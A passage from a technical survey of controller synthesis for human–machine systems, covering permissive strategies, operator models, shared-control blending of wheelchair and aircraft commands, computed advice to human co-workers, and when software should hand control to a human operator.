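| Placing services on cloud computers | 34,953 | 0.10 s | 4.73 s |
| Stock-monitoring app | 23,137 | 0.93 s | 47.62 s |
| Household energy use (looser limit) | 62,245 | 5.64 s | 19.40 s |
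| Investor in a futures market | 21,593 | 2.20 s | 208.95 s |
| Forming teams of software agents | 96,666 | 0.83 s | 3.84 s |

The solver finds a series of sound multi-strategies, each more permissive than the last, so a designer can stop it early and use the latest one. These multi-strategies could leave a lot of freedom. The app always had at least two data sources to choose from, in case one became unavailable. The investor had to buy shares immediately, but could then do anything and still expect at least 90 per cent of the highest achievable profit.

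### Offering a move at random

A multi-strategy can also make a move available only some of the time. At the lock, the panel could offer the early start for each boat with 84 per cent probability. Even if the keeper took every offer, the risk would stay just under 5 per cent. If blocking a move completely carries a penalty of 1, the total static penalty falls from 1 to about 0.32. In one case study, of a sensor-network protocol, randomising reduced the penalty from 2 to 0.38. Random offers, like STARs' random corrections, seem better suited to software than to people.

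With random offers, there may be no best multi-strategy. Suppose the keeper can only wait or open the downstream gate, and must eventually open it. If the panel blocks "wait" with any fixed positive probability each time, the keeper will eventually open the gate with probability 1. Halving this probability halves the penalty, but if it is zero, the keeper can wait forever. Deadlines for the keeper had the same problem.

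### Probability 1 and uncertain probabilities

*Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control* (Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo, 2024) extends strategy templates to stochastic games. The local rules are the same as before, but the specification now holds with probability 1. This suits a lock whose downstream motor fails at random in one attempt out of ten, because a keeper who never stops trying will still open the gate again and again with probability 1. These templates do not let the operator accept a small chance of failure, such as one of up to 5 per cent.

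For parity objectives, the algorithm replaces each chance situation with a small group of ordinary ones, computes a template for the resulting game without chance, and drops the rules about the added situations.

Phalakarn and colleagues also describe a controller that can still make co-live moves, which are allowed only finitely often. Each time it makes such a move, it multiplies the move's weight by a number below 1. They conclude that the controller makes the move infinitely often with probability zero, but this doesn't follow. The weight stays the same until the next use, so a controller that keeps returning to a situation where the move is available will always eventually make it again. The argument works if the situation also has a live-group move whose weight keeps growing. Otherwise, the controller would need to reduce the co-live move's weight at every visit, so that the probabilities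 have a finite sum.

All these methods need exact probabilities, which engineers rarely have. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) presents a method that computes multi-strategies from ranges of probabilities, with a guarantee that holds for every value in those ranges. If engineers knew only that an early start fails between 2 and 6 per cent of the time, the panel would have to block it for both boats. The method handled models with hundreds of thousands of situations and left substantially more choices open than a single strategy does.

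### A model of the operator

A multi-strategy is sound for every choice the operator might make, including the worst. A designer who knows something about how the operator tends to behave can add it to the model as further probabilities. The guarantee can then be stronger, but it depends on the operator behaving as modelled.

In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015) model an unmanned aircraft that monitors a road network with six waypoints. The aircraft mostly flies itself, while the operator steers its camera. If an image is poor, the operator has the aircraft circle the waypoint again. At three of the waypoints, the operator also chooses the next road. Some roads pass through restricted zones, where an adversary is more likely to detect the aircraft.

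The operator's workload is low or high with equal probability. This determines the chance of a good image, which is higher when the workload is low. A more proficient operator has higher chances at both levels. To model fatigue, a counter k records how many camera tasks the operator has done. When it reaches a threshold T, the chance of a good image drops by a factor f:

$$p(k) = \begin{cases} p(0) & \text{if } k < T, \\ f \cdot p(0) & \text{if } k \ge T. \end{cases}$$

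The operator's choices of road also have fixed probabilities. Combining this model of the operator with one of the aircraft gives a Markov decision process with about 60,000 states, in which only the aircraft's decisions remain to be chosen. PRISM, a standard tool for checking and solving probabilistic models, computes the best flight plan for this operator.

The best plan can differ greatly from one operator to another. Suppose the aircraft starts at waypoint 1 and has to visit waypoints 2 and 6 using as little fuel as possible. If the operator is cautious and always picks roads that avoid the restricted zones, the best plan goes to waypoint 6, returns to waypoint 1 and then goes to waypoint 2, using 8 units of fuel. If the operator tends to enter the zones, the best plan goes to waypoint 2 and then through a zone to waypoint 6, using 5 units.

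Fatigue matters less than the choice of roads. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 or 0.8, depending on the workload, a fresh operator needs about 1.2 attempts per waypoint. A tired one, with f = 0.7, needs about 1.7. Each extra circle takes 10 time units, so fatigue adds about 5 units per waypoint, whereas a single stretch of road takes 60. This probably explains why Feng and colleagues found that the operator's choice of roads had the largest effect on the mission.

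The software can also show the operator how much two goals conflict. In one example, the fastest mission takes about 400 time units and enters restricted zones 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the zones completely takes at least 1,040 time units. The operator can choose any point on the trade-off curve between these extremes, and the software computes a matching plan.

Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators, so they invented the parameters, guided by general trends in research on human performance. One study they cite found that people watching for rare signals responded less often after as little as three minutes and eventually settled at 70 to 80 per cent of their initial rate. The results therefore show how a plan can depend on the operator, but not how large the differences would be in a real mission.

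### An operator with unknown habits

Fixed probabilities describe someone pursuing a goal poorly. In *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains*, Muvvala, Wells and colleagues (2024) give the example of a robot playing noughts and crosses against a person who may be a novice or an expert. They also object to treating people as pure adversaries, because the resulting strategies are too pessimistic to guarantee much.

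Earlier work on robot arms avoided this pessimism by capping the number of times a person could interfere, for example at 30. After the thirtieth time, the robot would act as if the person would never interfere again, even though 30 interventions are evidence that more will follow. Muvvala and colleagues instead limit the ratio of human to robot moves, or include a probability that the person stops interfering. Within these limits, the person can act freely, while chance determines events such as whether the robot drops a block.

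Feng and colleagues also model the aircraft without assuming which roads the operator picks. The operator could then send the aircraft round the same three waypoints forever, so the mission might never end. To exclude this, they add a delegation probability, the chance that the operator leaves the choice of road to the software. This is easier to measure than a full set of habits because it doesn't depend on the map. For the three-waypoint mission, the worst-case average time is around 3,500 time units if the operator never delegates, and falls as delegation becomes more common.

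A designer can also assume something between fixed habits and complete freedom. If the operator has three roads to choose from, each set of probabilities for them is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for always picking the same road. Feng and colleagues let the designer mark out a region of this triangle, and the guarantee holds as long as the operator's habits stay inside it. A single point gives the original model with fixed habits, while the whole triangle lets the operator choose with any probabilities. If the guarantee is too weak, the designer can find the corner of the region that weakens it most and collect data on whether operators behave that way.

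### Blending two commands

The software in the aircraft model plans around the operator's decisions, whereas in shared control it can change them. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu, 2016) studies a wheelchair user who has to cross a room while a robotic vacuum cleaner moves around at random. The user and the software each give a command at every step, and the wheelchair acts on a blend of the two.

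Nobody can average "up" and "right" on a grid, so Jansen and colleagues blend probabilities. The human strategy $\sigma_h$ gives the probability of each command from the user in each situation, and $\sigma_a$ does the same for the software. The blending function b gives the weight of the user's command in situation s, between 0 and 1. The blended strategy is

$$\sigma_{ha}(s,a) = b(s)\,\sigma_h(s,a) + (1 - b(s))\,\sigma_a(s,a).$$

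In effect, the wheelchair carries out the user's command with probability b(s) and the software's command otherwise. The designer sets this weight low where the user's habits are likely to cause a crash. If the weight is always 0 or 1, blending becomes switching control between the user and the software.

To get the human strategy, the team recorded five people steering a simulated wheelchair and used inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding the goals that best explain someone's commands. They calculated that 265 samples are enough to estimate the user's chance of success to within 0.1, with 99 per cent confidence. Halving this margin of error requires four times as many samples.

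The software then repairs the human strategy by changing its probabilities as little as possible until it meets the specification. Let β be the required chance of success. The problem is

$$\text{minimise} \quad \max_{s,a}\,\big|\sigma_{ha}(s,a) - \sigma_h(s,a)\big| \qquad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{success under } \sigma_{ha}) \ge \beta.$$

Solving this problem directly is feasible only for very small models, because its equations multiply unknown probabilities of moves by unknown probabilities of success. The 2016 method instead changed the strategy step by step until it was safe enough, but did not ensure that the changes were as small as possible.

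Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*, found an efficient way to compute the smallest change. They use as variables the expected number of times n(s, a) that the play makes move a in situation s. The chance of success is then a simple sum. A largest change of δ means that

$$\Big|\,n(s,a) - \sigma_h(s,a)\sum_{a'} n(s,a')\,\Big| \;\le\; \delta \sum_{a'} n(s,a').$$

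For a fixed δ, all the conditions are linear, so a standard solver can check whether any strategy satisfies them. The algorithm first tries δ = 0.5, then 0.25 if a strategy exists or 0.75 if not, and continues halving the interval. After seven rounds, it has found the smallest δ to within 0.01. It then uses the blending formula to calculate the software's own strategy from the repaired strategy.

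### The wheelchair and the aircraft

The main test used an 8 × 8 grid with one vacuum cleaner, which gives 2,304 situations. The wheelchair had to have a probability of at least 0.7 of reaching the exit without a crash. One participant's strategy achieved only 0.546. In the 2016 experiment, the software's strategy achieved 0.906 and the blended strategy 0.747. When the same participant steered again with blending switched on, the blending mostly corrected intentionally bad decisions. In simulations, the blended strategy avoided a crash about 70 per cent of the time.

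For this participant, the older method changed probabilities by up to 0.15, and the new one by at most about 0.03. On a 20 × 20 grid, the largest change was 0.373 with the older method and 0.048 with the new one, but the new method took 28 minutes, compared with 15 for the older one.

Cubuktepe and colleagues also tested an aircraft that had to keep visiting three regions while avoiding enemy aircraft and restricted zones. They varied the minimum probability of reaching the next region safely and the maximum average time allowed to get there.

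| Required chance of success | Average time allowed | Largest change to the human strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80 | 0.054 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 0.126 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 0.380 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 0.100 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 0.163 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.598 |

In this example, tightening the deadline from 80 to 20 takes far more control away from the operator than raising the required chance of success from 0.7 to 0.9.

### Small changes and frequent overrides

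A repaired strategy can be close to the person's habits even if the software often overrides their commands. An example from Jansen and colleagues lets us calculate how often. A play passes through up to two situations. In each one, the riskier move brings it a step closer to failure with probability 0.6, and the safer move with probability 0.4. The probability of failure must not exceed 21 per cent. A person who picks each move half the time fails with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. The smallest repair reduces the share of riskier moves from 50 to 29 per cent.

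Several weights lead to this same repaired strategy. The first three columns after the weight show how often the machine makes the opposite move to the one the person commanded. The last column gives the chance of failure if the person always commands the riskier move but the software still uses a probability of one half for that command.

| Weight of the person's command | Riskier commands overridden | Safer commands overridden | All commands overridden | Failure if always riskier |
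|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 42% | 0% | 21% | 26.7% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 4% | 25% | 25.8% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 24% | 45% | 21.9% |
| 0 | 71% | 29% | 50% | 21.0% |

The largest change to the human strategy is 0.21 in every row, but the share of overridden commands ranges from 21 to 50 per cent. With a weight of 0, the software ignores the person's commands and imitates a slightly safer version of their habits. Minimising the change to the strategy is therefore not enough to leave the person in control. The designer also needs to choose the highest weight for which a repair exists, here 0.58, and the software then never overrides a safer command.

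### When the person does not behave as the model predicts

The last column of the table shows the risk of a high weight. If the person always commands the riskier move, the chance of failure exceeds 21 per cent in every row except the last, where their commands have no effect. The guarantee holds only if the person behaves as the human strategy predicts, or more safely.

The assistance itself may cause people to depart from the model. Suppose the weight is 0.5 and the person notices that the machine makes the riskier move less often than they want. If they command it 92 per cent of the time, the machine makes it half the time, as it did before the repair, and the chance of failure returns to 25 per cent. Cubuktepe and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that people give consistent commands, always intend to meet the specification, and do not adapt to the assistance.

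One experiment used altered human strategies, with probabilities that differed by up to 0.5 from the original. The smallest repair stayed about the same size, between 0.03 and 0.04 when the required chance of success was 0.7. But the software's strategy was recomputed each time, and it changed by up to 0.51. Software designed for one person may therefore be quite wrong for another, or for the same person after their habits change. The experiment doesn't show how much the chance of success falls if the person changes and the software stays the same.

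A designer can leave a margin for such changes by giving the person less weight. In the example with two moves, suppose the software always commands the safer one. If the person commands the riskier move at most half the time, a weight of 0.58 keeps the chance of failure within the limit. If they may command it up to 60 per cent of the time, the weight has to fall to 0.49. To guarantee the limit whatever the person does, it has to fall to 0.29. A person who commands the riskier move half the time would then get it only 15 per cent of the time, instead of 29 per cent with a weight of 0.58.

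## Asking the person for cooperation

Some tasks are impossible for a machine unless the people around it cooperate. Suppose a person and a robot assemble a product from pieces A, B and C. The person can join A to B or to a finished BC, and the robot can join C to B or to a finished AB. They must never work on the same B piece at the same time. The software can stop the robot from reaching for a piece the person is holding, but it can't stop the person from reaching for one the robot is holding.

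Tumova and Dimarogonas (2015), in *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems*, use this example to compare three ways of treating the person. If the designer treats the person as an adversary, there is no controller, because an adversary would reach for the robot's piece. If the designer treats the person as one more part of the machine, the result is a script for the person and the robot, in which the person touches only single B pieces and the robot touches only the AB pieces that the person has made. This is safe, but the person may no longer work on a BC. The third approach is to ask the person not to reach for a piece that the robot is holding. This request alone is enough for safety, and the person can still choose between B and BC.

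### Requests written by hand

The simplest way to include such a request in a proof is to write it into the specification as an assumption on the human. Schlossman, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Achieving Formal Guarantees for Human-Aware Controllers in Human-Robot Interactions*, did this for a robot that carries work between a counter and a worker's desk. The worker's backlog must never reach zero or exceed 87 per cent of the maximum, and the robot must keep returning to the counter with finished work. If someone blocks the robot's path, it asks them to move. The proof assumes that they have moved by the next step. With X for "at the next step", the assumption for each place j on the path is

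$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{blocked}_j \Rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\neg\text{blocked}_j).$$

The software computed a controller in less than five seconds. In a 30-minute test with a Toyota robot, the backlog stayed within its limits. Everyone who stood in the robot's way left by the next step, as the proof assumes, so the test doesn't show what happens if somebody stays. In the model, the backlog falls by 3.3 percentage points every ten seconds, so a worker with a backlog of 50 per cent runs out of work after two and a half minutes, and two colleagues talking in the corridor could easily block the robot for that long.

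The assumption is also stronger than the task needs, because blocking the path for two steps while the backlog is high does no harm. A designer who writes assumptions by hand has no easy way to find the weakest one that works.

### Guidelines that limit the person least

Tumova and Dimarogonas compute the requests automatically for safety objectives. In their example, no controller can stop a self-driving car from hitting a pedestrian who jumps out right in front of it. The guideline "never cross the street" would prevent such accidents, but it is very restrictive. "Do not cross if the car is close" would also prevent them and leave the pedestrian free to cross at other times.

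Their algorithm produces an adviser, which lists the moves the person should avoid in each situation. It first marks the forbidden situations as lost. It then marks every situation from which all moves lead to lost situations, whoever makes the move, and repeats this until nothing changes. The adviser lists every move by the person that leads to a lost situation. Unlike in the deletion algorithm for permitted moves, one bad move by the person doesn't make a situation lost.

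When a car is close, a pedestrian at the kerb can still avoid a violation by waiting, so the adviser only warns against stepping out. When the car is far away, it can still brake, so the adviser gives no warning. All the warnings on this basic list are necessary, because ignoring any of them makes a violation unavoidable.

Tumova and Dimarogonas then look for the adviser that limits the person least. They measure this by the average number of warnings per turn in the long run. Let |α(s)| be the number of moves that the adviser α warns against in situation s, and let $s_j$ be the situation at the person's j-th turn. The level of limitation is

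$$\lambda(\alpha) = \inf_{\sigma}\, \sup_{\tau}\, \limsup_{n\to\infty}\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} |\alpha(s_j)|,$$

where σ ranges over the machine's winning strategies and τ over everything the person can do while following the advice.

By this measure, an extra warning can make an adviser less limiting. In one of their examples, the play can enter either of two branches, one where the person gets a warning at every turn and one where they get none. A single early warning against the first branch reduces the long-run average from 1 warning per turn to 0.

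Warnings from the basic list are hard advice, and all others are soft advice. If the person ignores soft advice, the system is still safe, and the software switches to an adviser without that warning, although this adviser may give more warnings later. If the person ignores hard advice, the system has to stop immediately.

The measure counts warnings but not what the person loses by following them. Suppose a pedestrian can walk along a busy street or through a park. One piece of soft advice to take the park avoids all later warnings, so the measure ranks it above a warning at the kerb whenever a car is close. A pedestrian who needs a shop across the street would prefer the warnings at the kerb. They can ignore the soft advice, but only if they can tell it from hard advice, and Tumova and Dimarogonas leave the design of the interface open. The method had also not yet been implemented. It compares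 every way of adding warnings to the basic list, and the number of ways grows exponentially with the number of moves.

### Three conditions on an assumption

Avoiding bad moves is not enough for a liveness objective, because the person may also have to do something. Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, compute assumptions for all parity objectives. They require three properties of an assumption Ψ for a specification Φ:

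- Ψ is sufficient if the machine can meet Φ, against anyone who keeps to Ψ, from every situation where the two could meet Φ together.
- Ψ is implementable if the person can keep to it from every situation, whatever the machine does.
- Ψ is permissive if every play that meets Φ also satisfies Ψ, or in symbols, L(Φ) ⊆ L(Ψ).

A version of the toy lock shows why all three matter. The keeper decides what to do when both gates are closed, and software controls everything else. The software never starts the downstream gate early, but it can hold the upstream gate open indefinitely. The downstream gate must open again and again.

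| Assumption on the keeper | Sufficient | Implementable | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never waits for ever | No | Yes | Yes |
| Opens the downstream gate again and again | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opens the downstream gate whenever both gates are closed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opens the downstream gate again and again if both gates are closed again and again | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A keeper who never waits for ever might still use only the upstream gate, so "never waits for ever" is not sufficient.

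The software can make it impossible for the keeper to satisfy the assumption "opens the downstream gate again and again". If the software holds the upstream gate open forever, the keeper never gets a turn and the assumption fails. A controller that only has to succeed when the assumption holds then counts as correct, although no boat gets through. Implementability prevents a machine from technically meeting its specification by stopping the person from cooperating.

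The assumption that the keeper opens the downstream gate whenever both gates are closed is sufficient, but it dictates what the keeper does. It rules out letting in a second barge from upstream, which would do no harm. The office robot example uses a similar assumption, that everyone moves by the next step.

For a safety objective, the assumption that Anand and colleagues compute is exactly the hard advice. Soft advice that rules out a safe play is not permissive in their sense. "Least limiting" and "permissive" are therefore different aims. An adviser with few warnings may steer people away from harmless options, while a permissive assumption keeps all of those options open but may require more warnings.

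The computed assumptions use the same local rules as strategy templates, but apply them to the person's moves. If the play must keep visiting certain targets, the algorithm again works outwards from them. In each pass, it first adds every situation from which the machine can reach the current set without the person's help, so a live-group appears only where that help is needed. For the lock, the algorithm returns the assumption in the last row of the table.

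General parity objectives also need live-groups that apply only if certain other situations recur. The whole computation takes time of order $n^4$ for n situations. An earlier method looked for minimal assumptions, which is NP-hard. Anand and colleagues reimplemented its tool, GIST, and compared it with their own, SImPA, on 230 games from the SYNTCOMP competition. SImPA took 65 seconds on average and always found an assumption. GIST took 1,079 seconds on average, timed out after an hour on 59 games, and found no assumption in another 20.

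Anand and colleagues designed these assumptions for software with several components, where an engineer can synthesise one component so that it satisfies the assumptions of another. A person's behaviour can't be synthesised, so the machine has to tell them which assumptions to satisfy.

### Advice while the robot works

In *Follow my Advice*, Schuppe, Torre and colleagues (2023) turn computed assumptions about a person into advice that a robot gives that person during a task. They write the task in a temporal logic for finite plays and model the robot and the person as players in a stochastic game. They solve this game with the tool PRISM-games and compute from it the weakest assumptions about the person that are sufficient for the robot's guarantee.

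In his doctoral thesis, *Assumptions in Synthesis*, Schuppe (2023) explains that people's behaviour is hard to model explicitly because it depends on context and preferences. The method therefore doesn't try to predict what the person will do. Instead, the robot gives only the advice that is necessary, and its guarantee applies if the person follows that advice.

Schuppe and colleagues tested the approach in an online study. Participants saw the robot as safer, more intelligent and more compliant than one that gave more frequent advice based on stronger assumptions. Advice also led to fewer violations of the specification than no communication, so people do respond to it to some extent. But the online study doesn't show how people would respond to advice while working beside a moving robot.

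### Adapting before asking

A robot that commits to one plan may ask for help that it doesn't need. In an example from *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (Gitelson, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a person and a robot arm take turns to place or remove blocks on a 3 × 3 board. If both want to fill a diagonal but insist on different ones, they can block each other for ever. The robot should first try the other diagonal, and ask the person to change only if that doesn't help.

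In the main example, the robot must repeatedly reach a pattern in which at least four cells are occupied and no two blocks touch along a side. Such a pattern has blocks either in the middle cell of each side or in at least four of the five corner and centre cells. The person has a goal that the robot doesn't know, such as filling a diagonal. If the robot always uses the middle cells, a person who keeps filling a diagonal will always be in the way, because the centre block touches all four middle cells. If the robot uses the corners instead, the person's blocks help it.

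Before the work starts, the software computes a pair of strategy templates, one for the robot and one for the person. The person's template is permissive, meaning that every play that meets the robot's specification follows it. If the person follows this template, any strategy that follows the robot's template meets the specification. *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nayak, 2026) shows that software can compute such a pair in polynomial time.

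During the work, the robot picks at random among the moves its template permits. It doesn't learn the person's goal or predict their next move. But if the two keep repeating the same situations, the robot will eventually try something different.

The robot always warns the person about unsafe moves. For the other rules in the person's template, it tracks how often the person makes a co-live move, which the template allows only finitely often, or avoids a live-group. It asks for a change only while this frequency exceeds a threshold α between 0 and 1. For example, if the person keeps putting a block in the centre while the four middle cells are full, the robot eventually asks them to remove it.

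With a threshold above zero, the specification can fail even if the person ignores no requests. When the canal is to close permanently above the lock, the keeper may open the upstream gate only finitely often. If the threshold is 0.07 and the keeper opens the gate on one in every hundred occasions, the frequency settles below the threshold and the requests stop. The keeper still opens the gate infinitely often, so the specification fails. With a threshold of zero, the software would keep sending requests, but many of them would concern harmless departures.

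### Blocks and soup

Gitelson and colleagues ran the block task on a real robot arm and used a display to show requests to the person. The model had about 7,000 situations, and computing the templates took about 6 seconds. They demonstrated that the method works on a physical robot but did not measure how often people complied or how they felt about the requests.

The team ran experiments in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen often used to test cooperation. A robot and a simulated human cook, each with a recipe the other didn't know, had to keep producing soups. This model had about 68,000 situations, and computing the templates took about 3 minutes. The team tried thresholds from 0 to 0.10 and repeated every setting ten times. Each run ended after ten soups or 500 moves, whichever came first.

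| Recipes | Robot's recipe | Human's recipe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 3 onions | 3 onions | Every run satisfied both recipes, without any requests |
| Compatible | At least 2 onions | At most 2 onions | The human's recipe always succeeded; the robot's succeeded over 70% of the time even at higher thresholds, and both succeeded together up to 95% of the time at lower ones |
| Incompatible | 3 onions | 2 onions | No soup satisfied both; at a threshold of 0.07, each recipe succeeded about half the time |

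When the two cooks had identical recipes, random choice was enough for them to work together. Gitelson and colleagues argue that the method in *Follow my Advice* would give advice even in this case, because its robot follows a strategy fixed in advance. They didn't test this, because that method handles only tasks that end, and a fair comparison would have required changing the kitchen task.

When their recipes were incompatible, the human and the robot took turns, although nobody had programmed them to. They could cooperate because each specification only requires soups that follow its own recipe again and again. If each had required every soup to follow its recipe, one of them would have failed. A higher threshold made the robot more tolerant, so more soups followed the human's recipe and fewer followed the robot's.

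The human in these tests was a program that chose its moves with fixed probabilities for its recipe. The threshold affects only the robot's requests, so its effect on the percentages depends on how readily the program complied. A real cook might refuse more often, or stop looking at the display. The even split at 0.07 is also specific to this kitchen and simulated cook, so a designer would have to find a new value for real people.

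### Whether the person is still in control

The method of Gitelson and colleagues guarantees the robot's task only if the person eventually follows its requests, but the person still has several choices. Unlike a shield, which replaces an unsafe command, a request leaves the person's move unchanged. If the rule is a live-group, the person can refuse any finite number of times and choose when to help. They can also choose how to help if the group contains several moves. Because the person's template is permissive, it never rules out a course of action that would have let the robot succeed anyway.

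The person can refuse a request, but the robot treats every refusal as "not yet". Suppose the human cook knows that a guest can't eat a soup with three onions and therefore refuses to let the robot make one. The robot can't take this reason into account, so it counts each refusal as a departure from the template and keeps asking. The cook can prevent the soup by refusing for ever, which ends the robot's guarantee, but the robot's goal stays the same unless someone changes the specification.

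The guarantee is also limited to the robot's goal, because the software isn't given the person's. The human cook did well in the simulation partly because the team chose a suitable threshold. With a stricter threshold and incompatible recipes, the robot would ask more often, and a cook who always complied would make fewer of their own soups. If the person set the threshold, they could influence how soon the robot asks, but not what it asks for.

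Hard advice gives the person even less freedom, because they have to follow it immediately and every time. This is easy to accept in the street example, since the pedestrian presumably wants to avoid the car too. It is harder to accept when the specification protects something only the designer cares about, such as a production target, but the algorithm treats both cases the same way.

"Eventually" also makes it hard to say who is responsible if the task fails. No finite delay breaks a live-group assumption, so no record of past refusals can prove that a lock keeper has broken it. An employer who wants the downstream gate open by noon would have to put a deadline in the specification. Missing the deadline would then break the assumption, but the keeper would lose the freedom to decide when to comply.

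## Deciding when to hand control to the person

A robot that can ask a colleague for help still can't ask the driver of another car to stay out of its way. When an assumption about the surroundings fails, the software can instead hand control to an operator. The guarantee then depends on how early the software calls the operator and what the operator does next.

*Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) divides a human-in-the-loop control system into an automatic controller, a human operator, and an advisory controller that decides when the operator should take over. The paper follows the US road safety regulator's 2013 description of cars that drive themselves under certain conditions. The driver of such a car must be available for occasional control, "but with sufficiently comfortable transition time".

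The operator can also take control at any other time, for example by pressing a pedal, and their commands then replace the automatic controller's. The software never overrides the operator. Li and colleagues consider such overrides unsafe because the environment is hard to model fully, so they would not use a correcting shield here.

### Four criteria

Li and colleagues require four properties:

- **Monitoring.** The advisory controller decides from what has happened so far, up to the environment's latest move, and makes no predictions.
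- **Minimal intervention.** It calls the operator as cheaply as possible, given how likely a failure is and how much work the operator would have to do.
- **Prescience.** It calls the operator at least T steps before any unsafe situation, where T is the operator's reaction time.
- **Conditional correctness.** The automatic controller avoids unsafe situations until the call, and for T − 1 steps after it.

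### Finding the moves to watch for

If no controller can meet a specification, the environment has a winning strategy, called a counterstrategy. The algorithm uses it to work out when to call the operator.

1. Try to synthesise a fully automatic controller. If one exists, the system doesn't need an operator.
2. Otherwise, compute a counterstrategy and draw a graph of all the ways the play can go when the environment follows it.
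3. Mark the failures in this graph. A dead end, where the controller has no legal move left, violates a safety requirement. A loop in which the environment can keep the play forever violates a liveness requirement.
4. Choose a set of environment moves whose removal cuts every path from the start to a failure, leaving out moves that come too late to give T steps of warning.
5. Synthesise an automatic controller that meets the specification as long as the environment makes none of these moves. The advisory controller watches for them and calls the operator when one occurs.

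Each chosen move gives an assumption of the form

$$\mathbf{G}\,(a \Rightarrow \neg\,\mathbf{X}\,b),$$

which means that in situation a the environment does not make move b next. Software can check this at every step.

There are usually many ways to cut the paths, so the algorithm gives each move a weight and looks for the cut with the lowest total. This is a standard problem with fast solutions. A move from situation i to situation j has the weight

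$$w(i,j) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j \text{ is a failure}, \\ \dfrac{\mathrm{pen}(i)\cdot \mathrm{len}(i)}{c(i)} & \text{otherwise}. \end{cases}$$

Here len(i) is the fewest steps from i to a failure, c(i) is the number of moves the environment can legally make at i, and pen(i) is a penalty the designer sets. The weight grows with distance because an operator who takes over earlier has to drive longer. It shrinks with the number of legal moves because an environment that picks among them at random is less likely to pick the harmful one.

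Suppose one early move, two steps from failure, leads to a situation with two fatal continuations. With four legal moves and a penalty of 0.2, cutting the early move has a weight of 0.2 × 2/4 = 0.1, while cutting both fatal moves has a total weight of 2, so the algorithm calls the operator early. The designer has to keep all the early weights below 1, so calling late has a lower total weight only if it requires fewer cuts. "Minimal intervention" is therefore minimal only for the chosen weights, and may not mean the fewest takeovers.

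### Losing sight of the car ahead

In the driving example, car A has to follow car B along a two-lane road, and car C may get in the way. The squares in one lane are numbered 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and those in the other 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Car A can see two squares ahead unless another car blocks its view, and it must always be able to keep B in sight. In each step, A and C can move up to two squares and B can move one.

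With T = 1, the algorithm finds three moves to watch for, all from the starting position. In the first, B moves to 8 and C moves to 5. This is how the play can continue:

| Step | Car B | Car C | Car A | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 4 | The automatic controller is driving |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 6 | The call comes as soon as B and C have moved |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 | C blocks A's view, and A has lost B |

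In step 2, car A can't go around C through square 7, because two cars side by side may not cross paths. Staying at 4 in step 1 wouldn't have helped, since C can force a failure from there too.

In the other two moves, B stays at 6 while C moves to 3 or 5. The cars can then reach the dangerous position (B at 8 and C at 5) one step later, so these calls give the driver an extra step.

The first call gives the person much less time than "one step" suggests. The algorithm counts from step 0 to the dangerous position in step 1, but B and C have already moved when the call comes. Only A's move is left, and neither 4 nor 6 is a good position. The guarantee that the automatic controller will stay safe for another T − 1 steps adds no safe steps, because T − 1 is zero.

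*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) gives drivers' reaction times as 1 to 2.5 seconds. If each step lasted one second, a slow driver would need T = 3. But the theorem assumes that every failure is at least T steps from the start, and here the dangerous position is only one step away. The designer would have to make each step last 2.5 seconds or start the cars in a safer position.

### Switching according to attention

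Assuming a fixed reaction time ignores whether the operator is paying attention. Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, combine three Markov decision processes that describe the system under automatic control, the system under the operator's control, and the operator's attention. The software can request more or less attention, though the operator may not respond, and it can hand over control only when attention is high enough.

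The method balances the probability of meeting a temporal logic specification against the operator's effort. Both are discounted, so later success and later effort count for less. The resulting policies are Pareto optimal, meaning neither goal can improve without worsening the other. Once the system reaches a set of states where the software can keep meeting the specification with probability 1, a second optimisation keeps the system there with as little operator effort as possible.

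In one example, a robot arm has to put a small object and a large one into a box. The automatic controller succeeds with probability 0.85 for the small object and 0.5 for the large one, while the operator succeeds with probability 0.95 and 0.75, respectively. Using the operator therefore saves about 0.67 attempts on average for the large object, but only 0.12 for the small one.

The fastest policy requests the operator's attention immediately and hands over control as soon as possible. The lowest-effort policy never calls the operator. With a weight of 0.8 on success and 0.2 on effort, the software still uses the operator for the large object. If only the small object is left and the operator is already attentive, the operator tries to pick it up, but the software tells them they can relax afterwards. If the attempt fails and their attention has dropped, the automatic controller takes the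 next turn.

In a second example, a robot moves on a 5 × 5 grid. On pavement, the operator and the automatic controller both reach the intended cell 95 per cent of the time, but on sand the operator succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the controller 65. The robot is supposed to avoid all obstacles, but the printed formula contains G F ¬unsafe instead of G ¬unsafe. G F ¬unsafe only requires the robot to be clear of obstacles infinitely often, so the robot could hit one and still satisfy it.

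Fu and Topcu note that they assume the operator model is given and that attention affects only whether the operator can take over, not how well they perform. In their model, a tired operator performs as well as a fresh one, unlike in Feng and colleagues' aircraft model.

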